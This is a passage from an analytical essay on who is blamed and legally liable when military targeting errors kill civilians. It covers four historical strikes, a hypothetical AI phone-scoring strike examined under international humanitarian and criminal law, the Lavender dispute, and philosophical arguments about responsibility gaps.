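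Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias means reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. Once the strike cell had connected Ahmadi's car with an attack, an ordinary day of driving could look like preparation for one. The analysts in Takhar had read six months of phone data in much the same way. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reported that the cell also failed to notice a child at the scene just before the strike.

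Said found no breach of the law and no criminal negligence by any individual. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved". He left any discipline to commanders, and in December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would not punish anybody.

### Where the blame went

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 |
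|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 290 | 2 | 30, or 42 according to MSF | 10 |
| What the equipment or intelligence showed | An airliner climbing | An incoming missile, wrongly | The right compound, on the second check | A suspect white Corolla |
| Who decided | The captain, with a rear admiral's agreement | The Patriot crew; ranks not given in the British summary | The ground force commander and the aircraft's commander | A strike cell in Qatar |
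| Main cause named | Stress, lack of time and wrong reports from the crew | Eight factors, including broad criteria and training | Human errors and leadership failures, plus equipment faults | Execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication |
| Sanctions on operators | One censure of a mid-ranking officer, withdrawn | None | Reprimands, counselling or retraining | None |
| Sanctions on commanders | None | None | One removed from command; action against a two-star general | None |
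| Sanctions on designers | None | None | None reported | None reported |

By the highest counts, the four attacks killed 344 people. They led to 16 lasting sanctions, all for the Kunduz attack, and no prosecutions. None of the four ended with a junior operator being punished in place of everyone else.

The Vincennes case comes closest to Elish's idea. The official account cleared the captain because he had relied on his subordinates, and it praised Aegis while recommending changes to its displays. That left mistakes by a few people at consoles as the main explanation for what went wrong on the ship, and the only penalty proposed was for one of them, the air-defence officer. But these operators had more control than the people Elish describes. The correct altitude was available on their consoles, and the officer could have checked it at a glance. Crist's criticism of him was reasonable, though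 it was odd to censure him alone.

The Patriot crew had much less control. They had one minute to respond to a wrong classification that they had been trained to believe. Their case shows that blame does not always fall on the nearest human. Both countries' investigators treated them fairly and accepted that they had followed their instructions. The British Board traced the mistake to the computer's criteria and the army's training of its crews. It had no power to discipline the Americans responsible for either, and nobody had to answer for the criteria.

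After the Kunduz attack, people at several levels of the chain of command were blamed, though some thought the blame should have reached higher. Small Wars Journal quotes a witness statement from an officer who accused senior leaders of "moral cowardice" and said that troops in the city had asked for guidance at least three times without getting an answer. Responsibility for the Kabul strike was spread across so many people that nobody was blamed. Said may have been right that no single person caused that strike, but people were still in charge of the process that broke down.

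Whether investigators found that somebody had broken a rule explains who was punished better than the number of deaths does. The deadliest of the four attacks led to no lasting penalty. Investigators found clear breaches in Kunduz, but they found that Rogers and the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement, and Said found no violation of law in Kabul. Judging people by whether they broke a rule protects operators who follow a bad procedure. It also protects whoever wrote the procedure, because writing a bad one usually breaks no rule. If the rules required only the check B. described, in which an Israeli officer spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was male, this kind of inquiry would probably lead to no punishment for the officer or for the people who decided that the check was enough.

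Four cases are too few to show how often junior personnel take the blame. All four involved American forces and attracted intense publicity, which made it harder to discipline an operator quietly. Less prominent mistakes may have ended differently, with no public record.

### Reprimands and prosecutions

All the Kunduz penalties were administrative. A commander imposes such measures without a trial, and they affect a person's career rather than their liberty. To prosecute somebody, the US military has to bring charges before a court-martial, which can impose a prison sentence if the evidence proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

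The mildest administrative measure in these cases was the letter that Crist issued after the Vincennes attack. Crowe explained that a "non-punitive" letter is private, stays out of the officer's record, should not affect promotion and is meant to teach. He thought that publicity had made this impossible, and that was his main reason for withdrawing the letter, apart from his view that the officer was not culpable. His explanation suggests that the public record is likely to miss minor sanctions against junior staff, because letters like this one are supposed to stay secret.

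A formal reprimand is more serious. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, it can limit an officer's chances of promotion, and the armed services can later deny promotion or dismiss the officer. Commanders imposed no harsher punishment, according to the same document, because they considered the errors unintentional and took account of mitigating factors such as the equipment failures.

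MSF called the punishments inadequate and "out of proportion" to the harm, according to PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital*. Human Rights Watch's *Afghan Inquiry Slaps Wrists, Sidelines Justice* (2016) objected that the US military had investigated itself and decided there had been no crime. The military had brought in three generals from outside Afghanistan to make the inquiry more objective, but General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, appointed them, decided which of their findings to approve and chose the penalties for 12 of the 16 people. He rejected some of the broader findings as unrelated to the immediate cause of the strike. A trial would have tested the ground commander's account in public, before a court more independent of the chain of command.

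### What "no violation" settles

A finding of "no violation" means the investigator concluded that the people involved did not break the law, which usually makes a prosecution very unlikely. The target may still have been illegitimate, the intelligence poor or the procedures inadequate. In the Kabul case, the Pentagon accepted that all ten of the dead were civilians, and Said himself recommended changes to the procedures.

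Said's team reviewed the same data and intelligence that the strike cell had used. According to Overt Defense's *No Disciplinary Measures Recommended Over Mistaken Kabul Drone Strike* (2021), he thought it "not unreasonable" for the cell to have connected Ahmadi's car with Islamic State. Judging the cell by the information it had is fair to the people in the room, who could not have acted on information they lacked. But this approach takes the information as given. If software had rated a nurse 95% likely to be a courier, an investigator using the same approach could find the operator's decision reasonable without asking how the software produced that figure.

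A finding that personnel broke the law does not necessarily lead to a trial either. In Kunduz, Campbell concluded that some personnel had broken both the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) explains that this was not a war crime, because the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts" and nobody knew the building was a hospital. That is compatible with Hickman's finding that the ground commander wilfully broke the rules, since he could have known he had no authority to order the strike and still not have known what it would hit.

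John Sifton of Human Rights Watch said the claim that a war crime requires intent was "flatly wrong", Courthouse News Service reported. He found the failure to prosecute inexplicable. The disagreement is over whether recklessness can be enough for a war crime. It matters even more when an operator approves a name without knowing, or trying to find out, whether the software has picked the right person.

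## Who is liable in law when an operator approves the wrong person

When Bo (2025) reviewed the law in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, nobody had yet been tried for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system, so lawyers have to reason from general rules. In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) ask whether programmers, procurement officers, operators, battlefield commanders or their superiors should be held responsible for such crimes, and find the question hard to answer under existing legal frameworks. A hypothetical strike helps show why.

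### The strike and the rules that apply

An army fighting an armed group uses software that scores every phone in a city from 1 to 100, and a commander has ordered reviewers to accept any flag of 80 or above. One phone scores 86, mostly because of calls that a fighter made before selling it to a plumber. A corporal spends 20 seconds on the file, hears a man's voice on a recent recording and approves the flag. That night an aircraft bombs the house where the phone is, killing the plumber, his wife and their three children.

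The five deaths come under two rules. The plumber was the intended target, so his death comes under *distinction*, the rule that armies may attack fighters but not civilians. The planners expected his wife and children to die alongside a fighter, so their deaths come under *proportionality*, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Planners who honestly believed they were killing a fighter can therefore count his death as an advantage, even though the strike achieved nothing.

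Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, contains the detailed rules on attacks. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), defines the war crimes that the court can try. Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to either treaty, but both are bound by customary law, which consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as legally binding.

| | United States | Israel |
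|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Signed, never ratified | Never signed |
| Rome Statute | Signed in 2000, announced in 2002 that it would not join | Signed in 2000, announced in 2002 that it would not join |
| Duty to take feasible steps to verify a target | Binding as custom | Binding as custom |
| What to do when in doubt about a person | The Pentagon's manual has required a presumption of protection since 2023 | Its Supreme Court required careful verification in a 2006 ruling on targeted killings |

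The Protocol formally covers wars between states, but most metadata targeting has been directed at armed groups. According to Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, the duty to verify targets is probably customary law in both kinds of conflict, so the Protocol's limited scope matters less than it otherwise would.

The ICC can also try citizens of countries that have not joined it, if the crime took place on a member's territory. Afghanistan joined in 2003 and Palestine in 2015. The United States and Israel reject the court's authority over their personnel.

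### What the corporal had to check

Article 57 of the Protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not a civilian. It is debatable whether this covers a corporal who confirms a name and never sees the strike plan. A Swiss reservation to the Protocol, since withdrawn, limited these duties to officers commanding a battalion or more.

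The corporal's job title should not settle who is liable. If everyone later in the process treats the approval as proof that the plumber is a fighter, the corporal has in practice decided the plumber's status. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, warn that software that supposedly only assists people can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in "legally significant decisions". In the invented case, the corporal thinks the commander has decided to trust the scores, and the commander can say that a person checked every name.

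"Feasible" means practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. An army may therefore weigh the time and staff a check would take, and the targets it might miss as a result, against the civilians the check would spare. Wolf compares a system that is wrong about 20% of people with one that is wrong about 1%. For every 1,000 names, halving the errors would spare 100 wrongly flagged people with the worse system and five with the better one. An army might therefore have to accept a delay to improve the worse system, but not the better one.

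Wolf also distinguishes between a plausibility test, in which a reviewer looks at some of the software's data and asks whether the result seems right, and a check that uses a feature the software has not used. The corporal made the second kind of check by listening for a man's voice, but this could not tell the phone's owners apart because it had belonged to a man both before and after the sale. Comparing the voice with an older recording of the fighter could have exposed the mistake. If the army had such a recording and the comparison took three minutes, it would be hard to call that check unfeasible when five people were likely to die.

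The army also used the phone to find the house. Wolf treats locating the target as a separate stage with its own duty to verify. If a camera had shown the plumber's face, the army could have stopped the strike even after the corporal's approval.

### How much doubt is too much

Article 50 of the Protocol requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt", but does not specify how much doubt is enough. If any doubt were enough, an army could hardly ever attack someone out of uniform, so lawyers usually ask whether the attacker had reasonable grounds to believe the person was a lawful target.

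A score of 86 is not enough to answer that question. It might mean that 86% of people with that score are fighters, or only that the phone's use is more suspicious than most. The corporal would need to know which, and also how old the data was. Under the sensible test in *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL*, a reasonable decision requires a fair evaluation of the quality of the sources, the remaining uncertainties and the possible alternative explanations. The corporal could not evaluate any of these from a file that contains only a score and a recording.

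Human Rights Watch objects that scoring a whole population creates a presumption that some of its members are military targets, when the law presumes that they are civilians. Software can rank people without anyone presuming that they are targets, so the objection is strongest against the commander's order to accept every score of 80 or above, which prevents the reviewer from treating a person as a civilian when in doubt.

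The Israeli Supreme Court's 2006 ruling similarly required thoroughly verified information about a person's identity and activity before an attack, and put a heavy burden of proof on the army. Spending twenty seconds checking the sex of the phone's user would not meet that standard unless somebody else had already verified who the person was and what they were doing.

### Why the corporal is probably not a war criminal

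Failing to verify a target can break the law of war without being a war crime. The Rome Statute punishes "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians, and Article 30 generally requires both intent and knowledge. The corporal meant to approve an attack on a fighter. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if the accused lacked the required state of mind because of it. The mistake does not have to be reasonable, although a court is less likely to believe that someone made a very careless one.

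Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer whose work Bo's article answers, compares such cases to that of a soldier who attacks a vehicle believing it is an enemy tank. The soldier has made a terrible mistake but has not committed the crime of attacking civilians. On this view, AI creates a new problem only if it leaves more deaths unpunished than human error already does.

The main legal dispute is whether knowingly taking a risk is enough to make someone liable. A person is *reckless* if they know of a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway. Many European legal systems have a similar idea, *dolus eventualis*, for someone who foresees a harmful result and accepts it. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the ICC declined to extend liability to *dolus eventualis* in its case against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. In another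 Congolese case, against Thomas Lubanga, the ICC's appeals judges required virtual certainty that the result would follow.

The Protocol instead makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted "wilfully" to include recklessness when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. A national court that followed this reading could convict people whom the ICC would acquit.

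The result depends on what the corporal knew:

| What the corporal knew | Under the Rome Statute | If recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Only the score | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| One flag in ten is wrong | Not guilty | Arguable, probably not guilty |
| A warning in the file that the fighter had sold the phone | Probably not guilty, unless virtually certain that the new owner was a civilian | Probably guilty |
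| The phone's user was a civilian plumber | Guilty | Guilty |

Ignoring a warning about a specific phone matters more for the corporal's liability than knowing the error rate. The error rate applies equally to every name, so it gives the corporal no particular reason to reject the plumber, whereas a warning about his phone does. If the corporal saw the warning and deliberately left it unopened, many national courts would treat that as knowledge, but it is unclear whether the ICC would.

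In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, Bo (2021) argues that a recklessness standard would better capture the guilt of somebody who knowingly risks killing civilians in an AI-assisted attack. But Bo concludes that most people working with such systems would escape even this lower standard, because the machine changes what they know and understand about the risk. The corporal would escape it too, because somebody who has never seen the error rate, and whose screen gives no sign that the phone has changed hands, cannot knowingly accept the risk that it has.

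A further difficulty is that the corporal's main fault was failing to check. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) explains that the Rome Statute punishes the conduct of directing an attack, whereas the Protocol's version of the crime requires that death or serious injury result. Liability for committing a crime by omission seems limited to crimes that require a result, so a prosecutor who wanted to punish the corporal for not checking would have a better chance under the Protocol's version. Bo expects cases about omissions to become more common as the human role shrinks to supervision.

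Domestic military law can go further. An American court-martial can convict a service member of dereliction of duty for simple neglect. But if the written procedure required only a check that the target was male, the corporal did that check and neglected no duty. The result would be different if the procedure had also required reviewers to open every warning.

### The order as a defence

The operator's orders matter as a defence only if a prosecutor can first prove a crime. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, an order excuses a subordinate charged with a war crime only if the subordinate had a legal obligation to obey it and did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not *manifestly* unlawful. American courts-martial similarly ask whether a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known the order was illegal.

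Israeli law has a famous standard for unlawful orders. In 1956, Israeli border police shot dead dozens of Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim who were coming home from work, unaware that a curfew had started. The court that convicted the police said a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying over it, so that any soldier can see it is wrong.

An order to accept the machine's flags "even if the file shows that the person is a civilian" would be manifestly unlawful, and no corporal could rely on it as a defence. The commander's order to accept scores of 80 or above is less obviously unlawful. It can have the same effect on the plumber, but the corporal cannot see that from the wording. It looks like an instruction about paperwork, and a corporal could reasonably suppose that lawyers had approved the threshold.

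Bo cites the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, who calls a human mistake a *forced error* if earlier failures in the system made it inevitable. Somebody else had given the corporal 20 seconds, an old score and an instruction to accept it.

### The commander who set the threshold

The duty to verify clearly covers the commander, who decided how the army would choose its targets. Wolf quotes a committee that the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor created to review NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. The committee said the duty requires a commander to set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence, and to direct subordinates to use the available technical means to identify targets properly.

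Wolf thinks the first possible precaution with a scoring system is to establish its false positive rate, because nobody can weigh the other precautions without it. The commander then has to choose a threshold. In Wolf's example, 99% of the people who fully match a profile are fighters, but only half of all fighters fully match it. A commander may lower the threshold to find more of the remaining fighters, but has to count the extra civilians who would also be flagged.

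A commander who never asked for the error rate has not taken the care the law requires. One who knew that the rate was very high could be ordering an indiscriminate attack, which is worse than a careless one. Sylvia (2025) argues that a low threshold for selecting targets could produce an effectively indiscriminate campaign. Wolf agrees that an extremely high rate of false positives may make the method indiscriminate if human reviewers do not correct the errors. But no treaty specifies how high the rate must be.

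The commander's criminal guilt still depends on intent and knowledge. The Rome Statute covers people who order a crime and those who commit one "through another person", whether or not that other person is guilty. A commander who knew that the plumber was a civilian and had the corporal approve him as a target anyway would be guilty even though the corporal was innocent.

The law is much less clear about a commander who knows only the statistics. Suppose one accepted flag in ten is wrong and the mistakes are unrelated. A corporal who approves one name then has a 10% chance of approving a civilian. Over 50 names, the chance of approving at least one civilian is about 99.5%, and over 1,000 names the expected number is about 100. The commander who orders the whole campaign can therefore be virtually certain that it will attack civilians.

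A prosecutor could argue that this satisfies Article 30, which covers a consequence that a person knows "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The defence would reply that the crime concerns attacks on particular people, and that the commander expected each target to be a fighter. Every general in a long war knows that some identifications will be wrong, and courts have not treated that knowledge as intent to attack civilians. The defence probably has the stronger argument under the ICC's current case law. But its argument weakens as the error rate rises, and would be hard to take seriously if half the flags were wrong.

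A specific warning would again matter more than the average. If analysts had told the commander that many people in the city were selling their phones and that old scores were no longer reliable, continuing to accept those scores would look like recklessness. Taylor Woodcock and Jessica Dorsey make this argument about the Minab school strike in Opinio Juris, writing that relying on information known to be outdated is "arguably not a genuine accident, but reckless disregard towards civilian harm". They cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, who said analysts had repeatedly warned senior staff about target records that had gone years without review. The agency's rules required a new check every three to five years.

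That testimony would be strong evidence that the military failed to take precautions, but weaker evidence against a particular commander. A prosecutor would have to prove that the warnings reached that commander, and at the ICC would also have to prove more than recklessness.

The commander must also answer for the deaths of the wife and children. Under the Rome Statute, it is a crime to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be "clearly excessive" compared with the anticipated military advantage, but the statute lists this crime only for wars between states. In the invented case, the planners expected four civilians to die with one low-ranking fighter. There is no agreed threshold for deciding whether that is clearly excessive. A commander who had approved that ratio for every fighter on the list, without considering the particular house, would be in a worse position than one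 who had considered the house.

### Why command responsibility usually fails here

*Command responsibility* makes superiors liable for failing to stop or punish other people's crimes. Article 28 of the Rome Statute has five main requirements for a military commander:

| Requirement | In the invented case |
|---|---|
| Effective command and control over the forces | Met |
| Those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction | Not met, because the corporal lacked intent |
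| The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly | No crime to connect with the failure |
| The commander knew, or should have known, of the crime | No crime to know about |
| The commander failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it or to have it investigated | No crime to prevent or investigate |

Command responsibility appeals to people who want someone senior to answer for AI, because "should have known" is close to negligence and much easier to prove than intent. But the doctrine normally applies only after a subordinate has committed a crime. Software does not count as a subordinate, because it is not a person and cannot form an intent. So if the commander tells the operator less, the operator is less likely to have committed a crime for which the doctrine could make the commander responsible.

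The chain of liability would be restored if reviewers, under pressure to meet a quota, started approving men they knew to be civilians. They would be committing war crimes, and if a lawyer reported this and the commander did nothing, the commander could be liable without ever having wanted a civilian to die. Article 86 of the Protocol sets a slightly higher bar for knowledge, because the superior must actually have had information from which to conclude that a subordinate was committing a breach, whereas a commander at the ICC may be liable for not having found out.

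A commander can be liable for ordering the reviews or, separately, for failing to supervise them. The order is the better basis for a case, even though it requires proof of intent.

### The software's makers and suppliers

The ICC tries only people, so a company cannot stand trial there. Its engineers and executives can, and the most likely charge against them would be *complicity*, which means helping someone else commit a crime. Complicity requires a crime by the main offender. If neither the corporal nor the commander had the necessary intent, there is usually no war crime in which the engineer who wrote the scoring software could be complicit.

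To be liable under the Rome Statute, a helper must also have given aid "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A supplier whose purpose is to earn money from a defence contract can deny having that purpose, even when the crimes are foreseeable. A separate provision covers contributing to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and under it, knowing that the group intends to commit the crime can be enough.

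Customary law, as the Yugoslavia tribunal applied it, protects suppliers less. A supplier is liable if they know that their help assists a crime and the help has a substantial effect on it. Courts have convicted businessmen on similar grounds. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch to death because he supplied the poison gas Zyklon B knowing that the SS was using it to kill prisoners. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government chemicals that it used to make mustard gas.

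Both men supplied something physical to people who were committing deliberate crimes. A scoring system has ordinary military uses, and the company that makes it may never see a target file. General knowledge that the software makes mistakes would therefore not be enough to make the company liable. Its position would change if an army told the company it was using the scores to attack people it knew to be civilians, and the company kept updating the model. An engineer who secretly lowered the threshold to kill civilians could even be a main offender.

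Training data falls between these extremes. Suppose the maker labelled rescue workers as fighters because the army had supplied those labels. The maker would have contributed to the deaths of rescue workers, but probably would not have known the labels were wrong. If an engineer had noticed the problem and a manager had ordered the team to ignore it, there would at least be evidence that the maker knew.

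Bo also raises the possibility that officials who review new weapons could be liable. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be lawful. An official who approved the software without asking for its error rate might have failed in that duty, but a prosecutor would face the same problem of intent. It may also be hard to prove that one person's choice caused the strike. Bo points out that courts often ask whether the harm was foreseeable to the person on trial, and that an opaque AI model may make this test impossible to apply.

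### The state can be responsible when nobody is guilty

The state is responsible even if no one is convicted. Article 91 of the Protocol makes each party to a conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations. The United States accepted the same rule in the Hague Convention of 1907, and the rule binds Israel as customary law. The corporal and the commander both belong to the armed forces, so the state is responsible for what they do.

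The state is also responsible for what its soldiers do when they disobey its rules, as Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, points out in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). If an army's written procedures require a full investigation of each name and a commander orders 20-second reviews, the state is responsible for what the commander did.

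There still has to be a violation, and mistakes make that hard to establish here too. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* argues that states always retain responsibility through the commanders who authorise the use of weapons, but that the effect of mistakes under the law of war is unclear. If a state attacked a civilian after a careful investigation that reached the wrong answer, it may not have violated the rule of distinction. In the invented case, the family's lawyers would do better to rely on the duty to verify, because they would only have to prove that the army skipped a feasible check, not what anyone intended.

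In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military supply office. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign thought the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target. It also considered it inappropriate to blame senior leaders, because another agency had given them the wrong information. Although no court had ordered it to pay, the United States negotiated payments of $4.5 million to the victims and their families and later $28 million to China for the damage.

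China had the power to negotiate for its citizens, but the plumber's relatives might have no government willing or able to do that. The state may well owe them compensation that no court can order it to pay. American law bars claims against the government over its forces' combat activities in wartime, and Israeli law exempts the state from liability for acts of war. A foreign court would usually have to respect the state's immunity. Another country could sue at the International Court of Justice only if both states had accepted the court's jurisdiction over the dispute.

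A foreign state that supplied the phone records could also be responsible if it knew the circumstances that made the strike unlawful. The British case over the Takhar strike failed partly because nobody could show that British information had contributed to it, and a claim over supplied phone records would face the same problem.

### The dispute over Lavender

In June 2026, Taylor Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published the most direct legal criticism of a real scoring system, a paper arguing that Israel's use of Lavender violated the law of war. They discussed it that September in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). They argue that the violations are systematic because the harm comes from selecting people by their resemblance to known militants, not from occasional misuse.

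Emelie Andersin reaches a similar conclusion in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*. Andersin argues that the reported practice of checking whether a target is male cannot satisfy the principle of distinction, even if reviewers did it only occasionally. Andersin also considers it unlawful to keep using a flawed system without safeguards if civilian deaths are foreseeable.

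The opposing view is that the law regulates what an army does with a tool. Wood (2025) argues that, for autonomous weapons, the principle of distinction concerns how weapons are used, not the technology itself. Schmitt reasons similarly about Lavender and finds nothing inherently unlawful in it. Software that gathers scattered intelligence can stop an analyst from missing the report that clears somebody, and it can update old data faster than a person could. Schmitt even thinks that failing to use such a system could sometimes breach the duty to take feasible precautions.

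That is persuasive about the software itself. Armies have always relied on indirect signs of who is a fighter, such as a uniform. Wolf explains that several weak signs can together be strong enough, and that the legal question is how often the combination is wrong and what the army does about it. A statistical score is therefore not unlawful just because it is statistical. But this defence depends on the army's precautions, which the two sides dispute.

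*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, updated October 2026) repeats the IDF's account of human review at each stage and adds that a person's inclusion in Lavender "cannot be solely relied upon" to identify them as a target. Elliott reports that the Israeli academic Tal Mimran has also said that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject targets the software proposed. If an army follows those rules and the later reviewers look at the evidence themselves, its use of the software could well be lawful.

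Schmitt adds that critics of the 20-second review have isolated one step from a longer process. That objection is fair only if a later step tested whether the person was a militant. Schmitt analyses the systems in the abstract and does not assume that the officers' testimony is wrong. Schmitt writes that the reports, taken at face value, are "exceptionally troubling".

So even this defence of Lavender would not cover the commander in the invented case, who ordered people to accept the scores. The IDF's published rules would also forbid that order. The legal dispute over Lavender depends largely on whether Israeli commanders gave similar orders, as the officers told Abraham, or whether the reviewers were one part of a real investigation.

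## Whether anyone is morally responsible: the dispute over responsibility gaps

A court could acquit everyone involved in the plumber's death, and his relatives could still be right to blame somebody. War crimes courts usually look for intent, but people also blame each other for carelessness. Some philosophers argue that when a learning machine contributes to a death, it can be unfair to blame anyone, even for carelessness. They call such a harm a *responsibility gap*.

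### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary machines. The operating manual describes what a machine will do, so users who follow it are in control and responsible for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Machines that keep learning after delivery disrupt this arrangement. For example, Matthias describes a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings.

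Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war by imagining an aircraft, run by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Together the two articles give this argument:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen the result.
2. The programmers of a learning system cannot predict everything it will do, and may have warned the buyer about its limits.
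3. The commander who sends it into action does not choose its targets.
4. The user cannot supervise it if it works too fast for a person to follow or has information that the user lacks.
5. Blaming the machine is pointless, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
6. For some deaths, therefore, nobody deserves blame.

Sparrow adds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who that is and what their reasons were. On this view, it is wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be blamed.

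### From weapons to recommendations

Sparrow thought that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but that a version of it would return. A fighter pilot might rely on a display that labels other aircraft as friend or foe, and if the label is wrong, it is unclear how much to blame the pilot. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado in 2003 were in much the same position.

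*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) notes that people now raise the same worry about decision-support systems. But *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that a criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another, and only part of this argument applies to software that scores phones. The point about users applies, because a corporal with 20 seconds cannot supervise a score based on months of data. But a commander who sets the threshold and orders reviewers to accept the results has not left the choice of targets to a machine, so the point about commanders mostly doesn't apply.

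The point about programmers depends on whether the software keeps learning while in use. SKYNET's makers trained their software on a fixed set of examples and then measured how often it was wrong. They could not have predicted each score, but they could predict roughly how many mistakes it would make. Matthias dismisses such figures in a footnote, because knowing that 97% of lifts work well does not guarantee against errors. That is true, but blame seldom requires such certainty. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame, even if he could not have known which child he would hit.

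The argument also covers fewer deaths than it seems to. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes like the one on the plumber, each killing the target and four relatives, and software has misidentified ten of the targets. The strikes kill 400 relatives and the ten misidentified men, or 410 civilians in all. Fifty of them, the ten men and their 40 relatives, die because of the software's mistakes. The other 360 die because somebody decided in advance that it was acceptable to kill four relatives in order to kill one fighter, and there is no gap in responsibility for that decision, however unpredictable the software is.

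### Many hands

Organisations struggled to assign blame long before they used machine learning. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the *problem of many hands*: so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. In the plumber's case, the engineer expected the army to check the scores, the corporal thought the commander had approved them, and the pilot assumed somebody had confirmed the target. The Takhar strike shows that the same problem can arise without a learning algorithm.

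Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects both usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. Thompson would instead hold individuals responsible if they helped cause the harm and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. A common excuse is that somebody else would have done the same. Thompson answers that if this excuse worked for one person, it would work for each of the others, and nobody would be responsible.

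Thompson accepts that individual blame has limits, because the harm may be greater than all the faults investigators can find put together. But that is no reason to stop looking for the individuals at fault. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) criticises the official commission on the September 11 attacks for declining to blame anyone and citing a general "failure of imagination". Readers could not tell from its report whose job had to change. Said's finding of an "aggregate process breakdown" in the Kabul strike has a similar weakness.

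Voting can spread responsibility even more thinly. Imagine that three reviewers answer two questions about a target, and the army attacks if a majority says yes to each:

| Reviewer | Is the phone's user a fighter? | Is the man in the house the phone's user? | Would this reviewer attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

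The army attacks, although two of the three reviewers would have held fire. If the man turns out to be a plumber using his own phone, B wrongly called him a fighter but did not favour the attack. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a result by Braham and van Hees about group decisions of this kind. If a procedure leaves no gap and does not make different people responsible for different parts of the outcome, one person must be making the whole decision. A single commander could not do that for a list as long as Lavender's, because five minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 385 eight-hour days. A large targeting operation therefore has to divide responsibility and record who made each judgment.

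Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the supposed responsibility gap in AI is either the problem of many hands or the older question of whether a group can itself be responsible. This seems largely right for scoring software, since people chose the data, the threshold and the length of the review.

### Replies to the argument

*Commanders knowingly accept the risk.* Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the comparison with child soldiers to argue against Sparrow. They argue that leaders who arm children are responsible for the killings that follow, just as someone who gives a learner driver the keys and lets them drive alone is negligent. They conclude that those who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon are likewise responsible for its unjust killings. Wood (2024) similarly argues that someone will almost always be obviously responsible for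 deciding to deploy a weapon.

Simpson and Müller do accept a narrower gap, in blame. If engineers build a bridge to the proper standard and it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, nobody is at fault. Some products can meet such a standard only on average. Suppose regulators rightly allow a malaria drug to cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000. A company that stays within that rate is responsible for selling a drug it knows can do harm, but does not deserve blame when a patient hallucinates.

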